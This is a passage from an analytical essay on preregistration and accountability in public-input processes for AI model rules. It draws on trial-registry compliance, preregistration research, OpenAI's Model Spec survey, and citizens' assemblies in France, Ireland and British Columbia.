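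The FDA has rarely gone beyond reminders. In July 2026, its public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, contained eight formal notices, the oldest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It rejected a petition asking it to impose fines but agreed to publish the warnings that come before a formal notice (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). A company with an embarrassing result therefore has little reason to fear a fine for withholding it.

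Europe's newer system has similar problems. Under a law that took effect in 2022, sponsors must post results on a European registry within a year of a trial's completion. In May 2026, Bruckner reported on the first 234 trials to reach that deadline in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had not published meaningful results for the other 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out some of the primary outcomes, the number of participants, or both. Bruckner concludes that regulators had never checked the files' contents. By November, the European regulator had begun to keep promises to improve reporting, according to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026).

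Compliance is much better for studies that regulators ask for when they approve a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that companies met these demands for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. This may be because a regulator is waiting for each particular study, although the companies may also have had less to hide, since their drugs were already approved.

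### Economics: a registration number or a plan?

The main economics registry lets researchers register a study without saying how they will analyze it. They can attach a pre-analysis plan, which states the hypotheses and tests in detail, but nobody reviews it or requires it to meet a minimum standard. Because the plan is optional, the effect of registration on selective reporting can be studied separately from the effect of the plan.

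Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomized experiments in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the experiments, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan. The team looked for signs of p-hacking (adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes statistically significant) and publication bias (significant results being more likely to be published).

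One of their methods, the caliper test, compares the number of results just above and just below the usual threshold for significance, a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. In a narrow band around that threshold, honest reporting should make the two counts about equal. If 70 results fall just above and 30 just below, researchers or journals have probably been selecting the significant ones.

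Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias at the 5% or 10% significance levels. Registration with a pre-analysis plan was associated with less of both around the 5% level. Similarly, registering a public-input process as a "survey of public values" would probably achieve little unless the entry also specified the pipeline in advance.

This evidence is limited because researchers chose whether to attach a plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, because people who now write no plan could write a vague one. They also counted an experiment as preregistered if its authors registered it before its listed end date, so some may already have had data. Brodeur and colleagues wrote a plan for their own study before checking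 which articles had registrations, but they call the study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted the plan before starting the analysis.

Many pre-analysis plans are too vague. Ofosu and Posner, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, read 195 plans from political science and economics and judged that they were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

### Psychology: does preregistration produce more null results?

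Psychologists usually treat the plan as part of preregistration. In arguing for preregistration, Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three papers, including "van den Akker et al., 2024". That citation may refer to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which came out in print in 2024. *Preregistration in practice* found neither smaller effects nor more null results in preregistered studies.

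Van den Akker and colleagues took 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize and matched each with a similar study that had not been preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect.

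Van den Akker and colleagues describe three earlier comparisons that did find fewer positive results. Two of these, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Scheel and colleagues, are the other two papers Vaccaro cites.

| Comparison | Preregistered studies included | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) | Ordinary preregistrations and registered reports | 64% | 79% |
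| Scheel and colleagues (2021) | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues (2021) | Ordinary preregistrations and registered reports | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistrations only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

All three earlier comparisons included registered reports, whose plans are peer-reviewed. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded these reports to isolate the effect of preregistration itself. The contrast suggests that outside review may matter more than filing a plan, but the research teams also differed in how they chose the other studies and which hypotheses they counted.

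Preregistration may have reduced false positives even if the share of positive results didn't change, because the preregistered studies' larger samples would detect more real effects. As an invented example, suppose that half of all tested effects are real. Ordinary studies detect 50% of the real effects and report false positives for 20% of the rest, so 35% of their results are positive. Preregistered studies, with larger samples and less p-hacking, detect 65% of the real effects and report false positives for 5% of the rest. They also get 35% positive results, but only 7% of those are false, compared with 29% for the ordinary studies. Van den Akker and colleagues' results are equally compatible with preregistration having no effect on p-hacking.

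### Deviations that nobody mentions

Researchers who write a detailed plan may still depart from it without saying so. *Discrepancy review* notes that undisclosed changes are common in psychology, where they affect sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses, and in economics, where they affect hypotheses. Brodeur and colleagues also describe a study in which Franco and colleagues compared published papers with the original questionnaires from an archive of social science experiments. About 40% of the studies omitted some experimental conditions, and about 70% omitted some outcome variables. Such an archive is useful because it records what participants saw, even if the published paper leaves some of it out.

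Even leading advocates of preregistration can make mistakes with it. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 16 new findings from four laboratories replicated at a high rate when the laboratories repeated one another's experiments. They credited careful methods, including preregistration. One coauthor was Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, questioned whether the public records supported the paper's claims about preregistration.

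The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal said that the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the headline claim, although they had stated in the paper that they had. The journal also raised concerns that they had selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers agreed to the retraction because their statement about preregistration was incorrect, but they disputed the other concerns.

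The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments, but not the analysis that combined them. An organizer who registered only a survey and then called the whole process preregistered would make the same mistake. Registration still helped, because critics could compare the paper with dated records, but this took almost a year and depended on outside volunteers.

### Which of the useful conditions exist for public input?

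Registration seems to work best when the plan is specific, someone compares it with the final report, and breaking it has consequences. The evidence that specificity matters is the most direct, because the economics study separates registrations with plans from those without. Good templates can help researchers write specific plans. According to IOPS's *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of van den Akker's doctoral research, more comprehensive templates led to more usable preregistrations.

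It is less clear how to get people to compare a paper with its registration. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* describes a trial that sent peer reviewers at medical journals information about a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Reviewers may have had too little time or reason to use the information. *Discrepancy review* describes a feasibility study of a more demanding approach, in which one reviewer is assigned to compare the manuscript with its registration. A feasibility study can show that the approach is practical, but a larger trial would be needed to show that it makes papers more accurate.

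The 2005 editors' rule penalized researchers for not registering, but the same journals rarely penalized them for switching outcomes, and switching continued. No study has randomly assigned penalties, so this is at best suggestive evidence that penalties matter. Still, it gives reason to doubt any system that relies on goodwill after registration.

No organizer of a public-input process is known to have registered a full pipeline, so there is no registered plan to check. Some of the material needed for checking is public, including Huang and colleagues' data and the voting records that Gelauff analyzed. But moderation remains hard to trace, and nobody has the job of comparing a finished text with what its organizer promised.

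An organizer could fix part of this cheaply by naming an outside checker in the registration, paying them before the vote, and giving them the raw data and moderation log. Some checks would take much less time than COMPare's because a script could recalculate the scores and apply the cutoff. A person would still have to judge whether merged and reworded principles kept their meaning.

A penalty is harder to arrange. Conferences and journals could refuse papers about unregistered public-input processes, which would be the closest counterpart to the 2005 rule. This might influence academics and outside institutes that want to publish. It would have less effect on an AI developer, which can announce the results on its own website and use them to train a model without an editor's approval.

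## Can registration bind a developer that keeps the final decision?

Even if an organizer follows a registered plan exactly, the developer can still decline to use the result. OpenAI's August 2025 survey on its Model Spec is a useful case because the company published a fairly full account of how it got from the public's answers to the final text.

### From rankings to a revised Model Spec

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same responses. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were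 about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of how much people approve of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec required. Another model might interpret the same text differently.

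OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then judged whether people's written explanations supported each one. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the second method to become impractical as it surveys more people. Internal reviewers then adopted, deferred or set aside each proposal.

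| Step | What OpenAI did | What its staff could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Selected prompts where the right behavior is a matter of opinion | Which parts of the Spec came up at all |
| Responses | Had language models write four per prompt | Which positions people could favor |
| Comparison | Had GPT-5 Thinking apply the Spec | Which model's reading of the Spec to use |
| Proposals | Concentrated on the largest gaps and on widely shared preferences | Which disagreements became proposals |
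| Wording | Revised proposals by hand during the internal review | How far a proposal could move from its first draft |
| Verdict | Adopted, deferred or set aside each proposal | What counted as a good enough reason |

Preregistration could fairly easily fix the first four rows in advance. Even basic facts about them can become unclear afterwards. In August 2025, OpenAI described the four responses as three that covered a range of realistic opinions plus one from GPT-4o. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study that uses the same survey, reports that models drafted responses from various viewpoints and the team picked four at random. These may be two loose descriptions of the same procedure, but a registered plan would have made clear how the responses were chosen.

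The last two rows are harder to set in advance, and they determined which changes the public got. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, one adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the topic, politician or party. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains that wording. OwnYourAI also lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite considerable support. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, and the other erotica for consenting adults.

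Both political proposals concerned the same rule, which has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. OpenAI accepted the proposal that clarified the rule and refused the one that would have changed its substance. This fits OpenAI's statement that it is less likely to change rules with higher authority.

### Why the company kept the decision

OpenAI gives several reasons for not simply following the survey. Its reviewers considered risks the data could not show, such as whether a permissive rule would enable manipulation on a massive scale. They also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, which product changes were already under way, and what was practical to deploy.

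The refusal on tailored persuasion is the best example of a risk that rankings can't reveal. In an example from the Model Spec, a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not a case built around his circumstances. If it wrote one, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who ranks four answers to this man's question has no reason to think about impostors. They might also like a tailored answer for themselves and still object to a campaign sending tailored messages to a million voters.

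OpenAI deferred erotica for a different reason. According to OwnYourAI's summary, permitting it fit the company's existing intentions, but OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work first. A deferral like this has no built-in end, so it can become a refusal without anyone announcing one.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the proposals, whether adopted or refused, match what people meant. It adds that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy, and that participants judged behaviors one at a time without weighing one principle against another.

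For *CoVal*, which appeared in January 2026, the company went back to some participants to test a scoring system for model responses. Hitzig and colleagues built the system from criteria that participants had rated or written. They then asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new responses to 140 prompts. These people preferred the higher-scoring response in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Participants still could not vote on a change to the Spec.

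*CoVal* also shows how a technical choice can favor the organizers' wording. The full scoring system multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Many participants could rate a criterion that the organizers supplied, but when a participant wrote one, only that participant rated it. If the average ratings were equal, a supplied criterion that 16 people rated would therefore count twice as much as one that a participant wrote. Hitzig and colleagues say that other scoring methods may be better, and they released the data so that others could try them.

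OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company currently revises the document. Anyone at the company can propose an edit, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates. Changes come from public feedback, internal testing, policy decisions and new products. The company says it has made many changes in response to feedback, but the account does not describe any duty to answer a proposal from the public.

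### How a registered report binds a journal

With a registered report, the more powerful party, the journal, gives up part of its discretion in advance. The steps are as follows:

1. Researchers submit their research question, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can criticize the design while there is still time to improve it.
2. If the editors judge the question important and the methods sound, they accept the paper in principle, before the researchers have collected any data.
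3. The researchers carry out the study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), they can make only minor changes to the plan, and they need the editors' approval. They may add exploratory analyses to the final paper.
4. Reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan. If they did, the journal publishes the paper whatever the results.

In June 2026, *Nature* extended Registered Reports from the behavioral and social sciences and cognitive neuroscience to every discipline it covers, as its publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026).

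The best-known evidence for registration comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021), which compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers that tested hypotheses. Results for the first hypothesis were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

Factors other than the format may explain some of that gap. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, explains that researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, since a negative result can't prevent publication. Unusually careful researchers may also be more likely to choose the format. Only three of the journals in Scheel and colleagues' data published both kinds of paper, so the comparison is partly between journals.

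To reduce the last problem, O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in a standard paper. The gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. O'Mahony warns that the comparison can't establish causes, and matching by journal doesn't show whether researchers chose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

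The *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which used an early version of registered reports from the 1970s to the 1990s, provides something closer to a test with a known answer. Wiseman and colleagues (2019), in *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*, found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in its registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in its other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, honest testing at the usual threshold should produce significant results about 5% of the time. Allowing for chance, only the registered reports are compatible with that figure.

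It is less clear how much acceptance in advance adds to an ordinary preregistration. Van den Akker and colleagues describe a study by Schäfer and Schwarz that found similar average effect sizes in registered reports (0.18) and in other preregistered papers (0.22). Still, a journal can reject a perfectly executed study for being dull unless it has already agreed not to, and a public plan alone does not prevent this.

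### What would a developer promise?

When a scientific journal accepts a study before the results are known, the researcher loses the main reason to tilt them. An institute that runs a public-input process has a similar reason to tilt its results if it wants the developer to adopt its text and hire it again. The developer's veto can therefore influence the process even if the developer never uses it. For example, if the institute's staff know that the developer will never accept a principle against working with the military, they may set the cutoff so that the principle narrowly fails.

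A developer could make at least three promises before the first vote:

| Promise | What the developer gives up | How it could still avoid an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the result | Refusing after seeing it | Keep the topic off the agenda, or adopt the text without training on it |
| Publish the result whatever it is | Hiding it | Publish it and do nothing |
| Give reasons for each refusal by a set date | Refusing silently | Give reasons too vague to dispute |

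A promise to adopt the outcome is the closest match to a journal's acceptance, but it is much riskier for a developer. A developer that adopts a bad rule has to train a model on it and deal with the consequences, whereas a disappointing study only takes up a few pages of a journal. The promise also makes sense only if participants approve the actual text. If OpenAI had promised to adopt the outcome of its 2025 survey, it would have bound itself to rules that its own researchers and models had inferred from rankings. A final vote on the proposed wording would fix this, but it would require another round of recruitment.

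Even if a developer keeps a promise to adopt the results of public input, the model's behavior might not change. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow its Model Spec and that training may lag behind an update. The promise would therefore need one date for the new text and another for a test of whether the model follows it.

A company's research team can't commit the legal, product and safety staff who approve the final document, so those staff would have to sign the registration themselves. O'Mahony describes a rough precedent in a few partnerships where a journal and a funder assess a plan together, and the researchers receive funding and acceptance for publication at the same time. A developer and an outside institute could similarly review a plan together before either knew what the public wanted.

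The promise to publish is the easiest to secure. An institute can write into its contract that it will release the full result on a fixed date, with or without the developer's consent. If the institute holds the data, publication does not depend on the developer's later goodwill.

### The French promise of "no filter"

France tested a strong promise of this kind on a national scale. In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. The organizers chose 150 people by lot to reflect the diversity of the population. CESE, the state advisory council that organized the convention, describes their task in *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) as finding ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members worked for more than eight months and delivered their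 proposals on June 21, 2020.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals. According to *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020), President Macron had committed from the start to submit the most fully developed ones "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or to direct application by regulation. The first two routes committed him only to passing proposals on, since he could hardly promise how voters or parliament would decide. The third committed him to putting proposals into effect, because the government can issue regulations itself. The pledge did not specify which proposals were developed enough to qualify or how much redrafting would count as a filter.

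Macron gave a first response eight days after receiving the proposals. He rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 without filter, as the French news site Natura Sciences reports. The three were a constitutional amendment on the environment, a 4% tax on dividends, and a speed limit of 110 kilometers per hour, according to Xony's *Emmanuel Macron on Convention Citoyenne*. The refusal rate was nominally 2%, but Macron chose the exceptions after reading the proposals, which registration is supposed to prevent.

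The larger dispute concerned the 146 proposals. The government put some of them into a climate bill, and a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, complained in a question that the bill took up only part of the convention's conclusions, contrary to the president's promise. Ecocide, meaning serious destruction of the environment, shows why the two sides could count differently. The convention wanted to make it a crime, the gravest category in French law. The government proposed a lesser category of offense, so someone could count the convention's proposal as adopted, weakened or refused. The convention's members later gave the government's response on ecocide an average grade of 2.7 out of 10. A source at the environment ministry told reporters that the low marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about its disagreement on ecocide.

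Other proposals prompted similar arguments. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, a list by a network of French environmental groups, covers 12 measures that the government described as partly or fully implemented but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where the network thought they belonged. One called for developing compostable packaging made from plant-based and similar materials. In its comment on that measure, the government cited €80 million to help local authorities meet their obligations on organic waste. That spending may be worthwhile, but it is hard to see as the same proposal. These 12 measures alone make up 8% of the total.

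The campaign group Attac France argues that Macron also abandoned three packages of free-trade proposals without openly rejecting them, which it calls "hidden" refusals. For example, the European Union's trade agreement with Canada continued to apply although it had not been fully ratified. Attac concedes that the government came out against the trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. All of these critics wanted stronger climate policy, so they had reason to count strictly, while the government had reason to count generously.

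The president's promise gave the members a public standard against which to judge the government, and the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de membres de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2021) records that a parliamentary committee heard some of them in February 2021. But counting the adopted proposals couldn't settle whether he had kept his word. An AI developer could avoid much of this argument by stating in the registration what will count as adopting a proposal. It might promise to insert the exact wording that participants approved, and to list any altered version as a refusal with a counterproposal. It would also have to name the excluded topics before the vote, when it can't yet know which exclusions it will need.

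### Does a veto make registration empty?

A developer has reasons beyond its own convenience to keep a veto. A thousand survey participants have no mandate from the many more people who use a model and bear the consequences of a bad rule. Participants may also lack information that the developer has, including some that it can't safely publish. A promise to adopt the winning rule wouldn't justify training a model to follow it if the rule would help people build weapons.

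The opposing argument is that registering a process does not change the outcome if the company keeps an unlimited veto. The company acts on the results it likes and finds reasons to reject the rest. It can then describe its model as shaped by the public, even though the public changed nothing the company wanted to keep. Trial registries show that people with a stake in a result often break rules they have agreed to, so a company that has agreed to no limits on its veto is unlikely to restrain itself.

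This argument is right that the developer keeps the power to decide, but it overlooks how registration limits what the developer can claim. Suppose a developer is considering ten changes to its rules, five it likes and five it dislikes. A registered process finds public support for six, three of each kind. The developer adopts the three it likes and refuses the three it dislikes. If it has to publish the full result, everyone can see that it adopted half of what the public supported and that every refusal suited the developer.

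Without registration, the same developer could search for a pipeline that finds public support for four of the changes it likes and one it can tolerate. It could then adopt all five and announce that it had accepted everything the public asked for. It would look far more responsive, although the public had less influence. So a high adoption rate is poor evidence that a developer listens, unless outsiders know that the developer could not choose which proposals the process produced.

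A developer with a veto can block a change, but registration and guaranteed publication together keep it from inventing public support for one. This protection is worth having even if the developer refuses a great deal. Registration alone doesn't provide it, because a developer could run several registered processes and mention only the ones whose results it liked.

Reasons for refusal are useful only if someone could show that they are wrong. OpenAI's reason for barring tailored political persuasion meets this standard because a critic could propose a narrower rule and test whether impostors can still get around it. A critic cannot test "practical deployment constraints" unless the company says what the constraint is and when it might end. A registration could list the permitted grounds for refusal, require evidence each time one is used, and treat any deferral past a fixed date as a refusal.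 The developer would still judge its own reasons, but it could no longer invent a new kind of reason after seeing an inconvenient result.

Promising in advance to adopt whatever the public chooses seems reasonable for some rules and reckless for others. OpenAI already separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users or outside developers can change. A developer could keep its veto over hard rules and promise to adopt the public's choice on certain defaults, such as how much detail an answer gives or whether the assistant volunteers criticism. If the public chose badly, a user could switch the behavior off.

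## What would a deliberative process lose if its design were fixed in advance?

So far, participants have mostly voted while an organizer decides what to do with the votes. Theorists of deliberation expect more of them. Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the discussion in which people form their views, not from adding up views they already had. Two years later, Joshua Cohen described an ideal in which everyone can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions and give reasons for or against them. People who can only choose from somebody else's list can't do much of what Cohen describes.

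A group still eventually needs a list to vote on. Yang and Bachmann summarize an argument by Chambers and Warren that voting helps deliberation, partly because it gives the discussion a fair way to end, keeps dissent on record and defines the issue clearly enough to argue about. It is harder to decide when the list should stop changing.

### Why participants might need a different ballot

Suppose 100 people spend four weekends discussing how an AI assistant should respond when a user asks for its opinion on a contested political issue, the question in the hypothetical registration above. On the first weekend they learn that chatbots can shift people's views, and they ask to hear from a researcher who studies persuasion. The organizer hadn't invited one, so the planned evidence has to change.

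By the second weekend, some participants have revised their views. A fixed ballot can record switches between listed answers, but some participants now want the assistant to decline to answer on abortion and to answer on immigration, and the ballot lists only rules that cover every issue. Others reject the question because they care more about whether the assistant remembers the user's politics than about whether it gives an opinion. On the third weekend, someone suggests that the assistant should ask what the user values and then explain which position fits, an idea nobody on the staff had thought of.

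An organizer who keeps the original ballot may never find out what it left out. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment on what people value in a job. Virtually everyone who was shown a list of five answers picked one of them. When other people answered the same question without a list, nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't among those five, which the results from the first group didn't reveal.

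### Surveys that participants help to write

Salganik and Levy's remedy is the wiki survey, which grows as people take part. They propose that it be greedy, collaborative and adaptive. A greedy survey accepts as much or as little as each person wants to contribute. A collaborative one lets people add items for later participants to judge. An adaptive one uses the answers so far to choose the questions from which the organizer will learn most.

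Registration affects the last two principles differently. An organizer can fully register an adaptive survey by publishing the formula that picks the next question, such as Polis's routing formula, before anyone answers. But when participants write the items during the process, the organizer can register only the rules for handling them.

New York's mayor's office ran a wiki survey in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. It started with 25 ideas, and participants submitted 464 more over about four months. People chose between two ideas at a time, and those who left early never saw ideas submitted later. The 489 ideas made more than 119,000 possible pairs, and the 1,436 participants gave 31,893 responses, or about 22 each.

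Salganik and Levy fill the gaps with a statistical model that uses other people's answers to estimate how much each person would value ideas they never judged. Openness to new ideas therefore makes the ranking depend more on the model's assumptions, which an organizer could adjust after seeing the votes. The mayor's office also had to approve each new idea before others could see it.

The format suits some questions better than others. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) notes that choosing between pairs may not be useful when the options don't compete. Principles for a model often don't compete, since a constitution can ask for both honesty and accessibility. Some structure at the start also helps. The Anthropic organizers found that their pilots without seed statements confused people.

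### How Irish citizens rewrote a ballot

In 2016, the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, with the judge Mary Laffoy as chair. Its first topic was Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out nearly all abortions.

The plan changed along the way. Laffoy had hoped to finish in four weekends, but in January 2017 she saw that the members would need a fifth to prepare recommendations and work their own suggestions into the ballot, according to her statement published by the parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). An earlier Irish convention had written its ballot and voted in one Sunday morning, according to a background note from the Citizens' Assembly (2023).

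After the fourth weekend, members suggested what the ballot should cover. Laffoy, her staff and a group of legal advisers turned the suggestions into a draft ballot. Their outline for the *Final Weekend on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* told members to "take ownership of the ballot" and explained how they could change it. Laffoy would consider each suggestion and put those she found suitable on the screen for the members to accept or reject. If they rejected a change, the original wording would stand.

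According to the transcript from the Citizens' Assembly (2017), members voted on Saturday 79 to 12 against keeping the article in full, and 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it. The third ballot was about whether parliament or the constitution should settle the details. In the *Draft Full Ballot Paper*, both options mentioned "any rights of the unborn" but neither mentioned the woman's rights.

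One member proposed adding "any rights of the woman". Another worried that this wording might let parliament legislate about every part of a woman's life, so the phrase became "any rights of the pregnant woman". A majority approved the change by a show of hands, and members then voted 51 to 38 to leave the details to parliament.

On Sunday they turned to the reasons for which abortion should be legal. The draft listed eight reasons, but by the time they voted there were 13, plus a separate question. The table shows the main requests from both days. Percentages exclude people who preferred not to state an opinion.

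| What a member asked for | What happened | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Add socio-economic reasons | Added | 72% would allow abortion for these reasons |
| Drop "serious" from "serious risk to health" | Added versions without the word and kept the others | 78% without "serious", 91% with it |
| Stop separating physical from mental health | Added combined versions and a separate question | 72% agreed that the law should not distinguish them |
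| Replace "available on request", which sounded flippant | Changed to "no restriction as to reasons" | 64% would allow this |
| Delete the separate physical and mental versions | Advisers declined, because some members might want to distinguish them | No vote |
| Add incest as a reason | Left out after an adviser explained what "rape" already covered | No vote |
| Delete "any rights of the unborn" from one option on the third ballot | Laffoy refused to put it to the members | No vote |
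| Run the second ballot again | Laffoy saw no basis for it | No vote |

A fixed ballot would have missed the difference between allowing abortion for socio-economic reasons, which 60 members supported, and allowing it without any restriction, which only 52 did. An adviser had thought that the unrestricted option already covered the socio-economic item. By including two versions of the health item, the members also in effect created a small robustness test, which showed parliament that the word "serious" made a difference of 12 votes.

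Editing a ballot on the day also had drawbacks. Staff noticed a missing word after people had begun voting on the third ballot, so they threw away the votes already cast and restarted the vote. One member reported being "so confused" about how to get the intended result through the remaining ballots. On Sunday the assembly finished more than two hours late.

It is also easy to exaggerate how much the late changes mattered. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved a constitutional amendment allowing parliament to legislate for abortion, as Carnegie UK reports. Doyle and Walsh, who were two of the assembly's legal advisers and so aren't neutral judges, argue in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (2020) that the assembly helped build support for one version of reform, abortion on request in the first 12 weeks. But that version was already available on the draft ballot before the members changed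 it that weekend. The draft drew on four weekends of discussion and the members' suggestions. So the members would have lost a good deal if Laffoy had fixed the ballot before their first meeting, but much less if she had fixed it just before their last.

### The change that members could not vote on

The refusal to consider deleting "any rights of the unborn" is harder to judge. The member who proposed it wanted parliament to have full control and feared that the phrase would bring back the old article in different wording. The advisers thought that deleting it could instead limit parliament's control, because a court might find that another part of the constitution protected the unborn. They also wanted the two options to differ only in who would decide. Laffoy agreed and offered the members a choice between the original draft and the version that added the pregnant woman's rights.

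The amendment that voters approved a year later allows the law to regulate the termination of pregnancy and doesn't mention rights of the unborn, so it is close to what the member had asked for. By then, the Supreme Court had ruled that the unborn had no constitutional rights outside Article 40.3.3, which removed much of the legal danger. Laffoy's reason was good when she gave it, but the members had spent five weekends on the subject and had heard the legal argument, so they could have decided for themselves whether to take the risk.

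### A narrow mandate in British Columbia

British Columbia gave its 2004 assembly on electoral reform a much narrower task. The 160 members, selected almost at random, could recommend keeping the voting system or adopting another one. They could consider only how votes turn into seats, and any new system had to fit the Canadian constitution and the province's parliamentary form of government. A member who concluded that the main problem was campaign money or party discipline could address it only through changes to the voting system.

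The government had fixed the subject, but within those limits the members had a lot of freedom to write their own proposal. They spent months learning about voting systems, held public hearings and worked out two alternatives in detail. They preferred the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats, to a mixed system by 123 votes to 31. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote to the province.

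The narrow mandate probably also made the government's promise easier to keep. The government could promise a referendum on any new system the assembly recommended because it knew roughly what kind of proposal to expect. It held the referendum in 2005, and 57.7% voted for the new system, just short of the 60% required. The French president made a similar promise to a convention that could propose almost anything about the climate, and then made exceptions. The comparison is loose because the governments and subjects were very different, but it suggests that participants may gain influence over a decision by giving up some control of the question.

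### Asking the same questions twice

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, keep the questions fixed on purpose. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Then they fill in the same questionnaire again.

South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and Jang and colleagues later tried to simulate the poll's participants. Support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% to 57%, while the undecided share fell from about 36% to 3%. If the organizers had reworded the question halfway through, nobody could have told how much of the change came from the new wording. Organizers can also check whether opinion would have changed without deliberation by giving both questionnaires to a control group that doesn't deliberate.

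When the design is fixed in advance, participants give up any say over the answer choices. A Korean participant who wanted to finish one reactor and abandon the other had no answer that matched this view. Participants still influence the evidence a little, because they choose what to ask the experts. But if their discussions lead to a new idea, the second questionnaire has no place for it.

People may accept a fixed set of choices more readily if they understand why others disagree. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had 181 people vote on three ready-made proposals about work, such as raising the minimum wage. Some used a display that placed other people on a scale of predicted support and played recordings of the experiences behind their views. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences, yet those who had used the display rated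 the process as more legitimate and trusted it more. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The experiment did not let anyone rewrite the proposals, so it doesn't show whether that would have helped more.

### Binding oneself and binding other people

The principled objection to preregistration is that it commits participants, as well as the organizer, to a design the participants had no part in writing.

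The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point about constitutions. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he studied people who limit their own future choices, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster argued that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind somebody else, such as a rival group or a later generation, so he warned against seeing a constitution as a society limiting its own choices the way Ulysses did.

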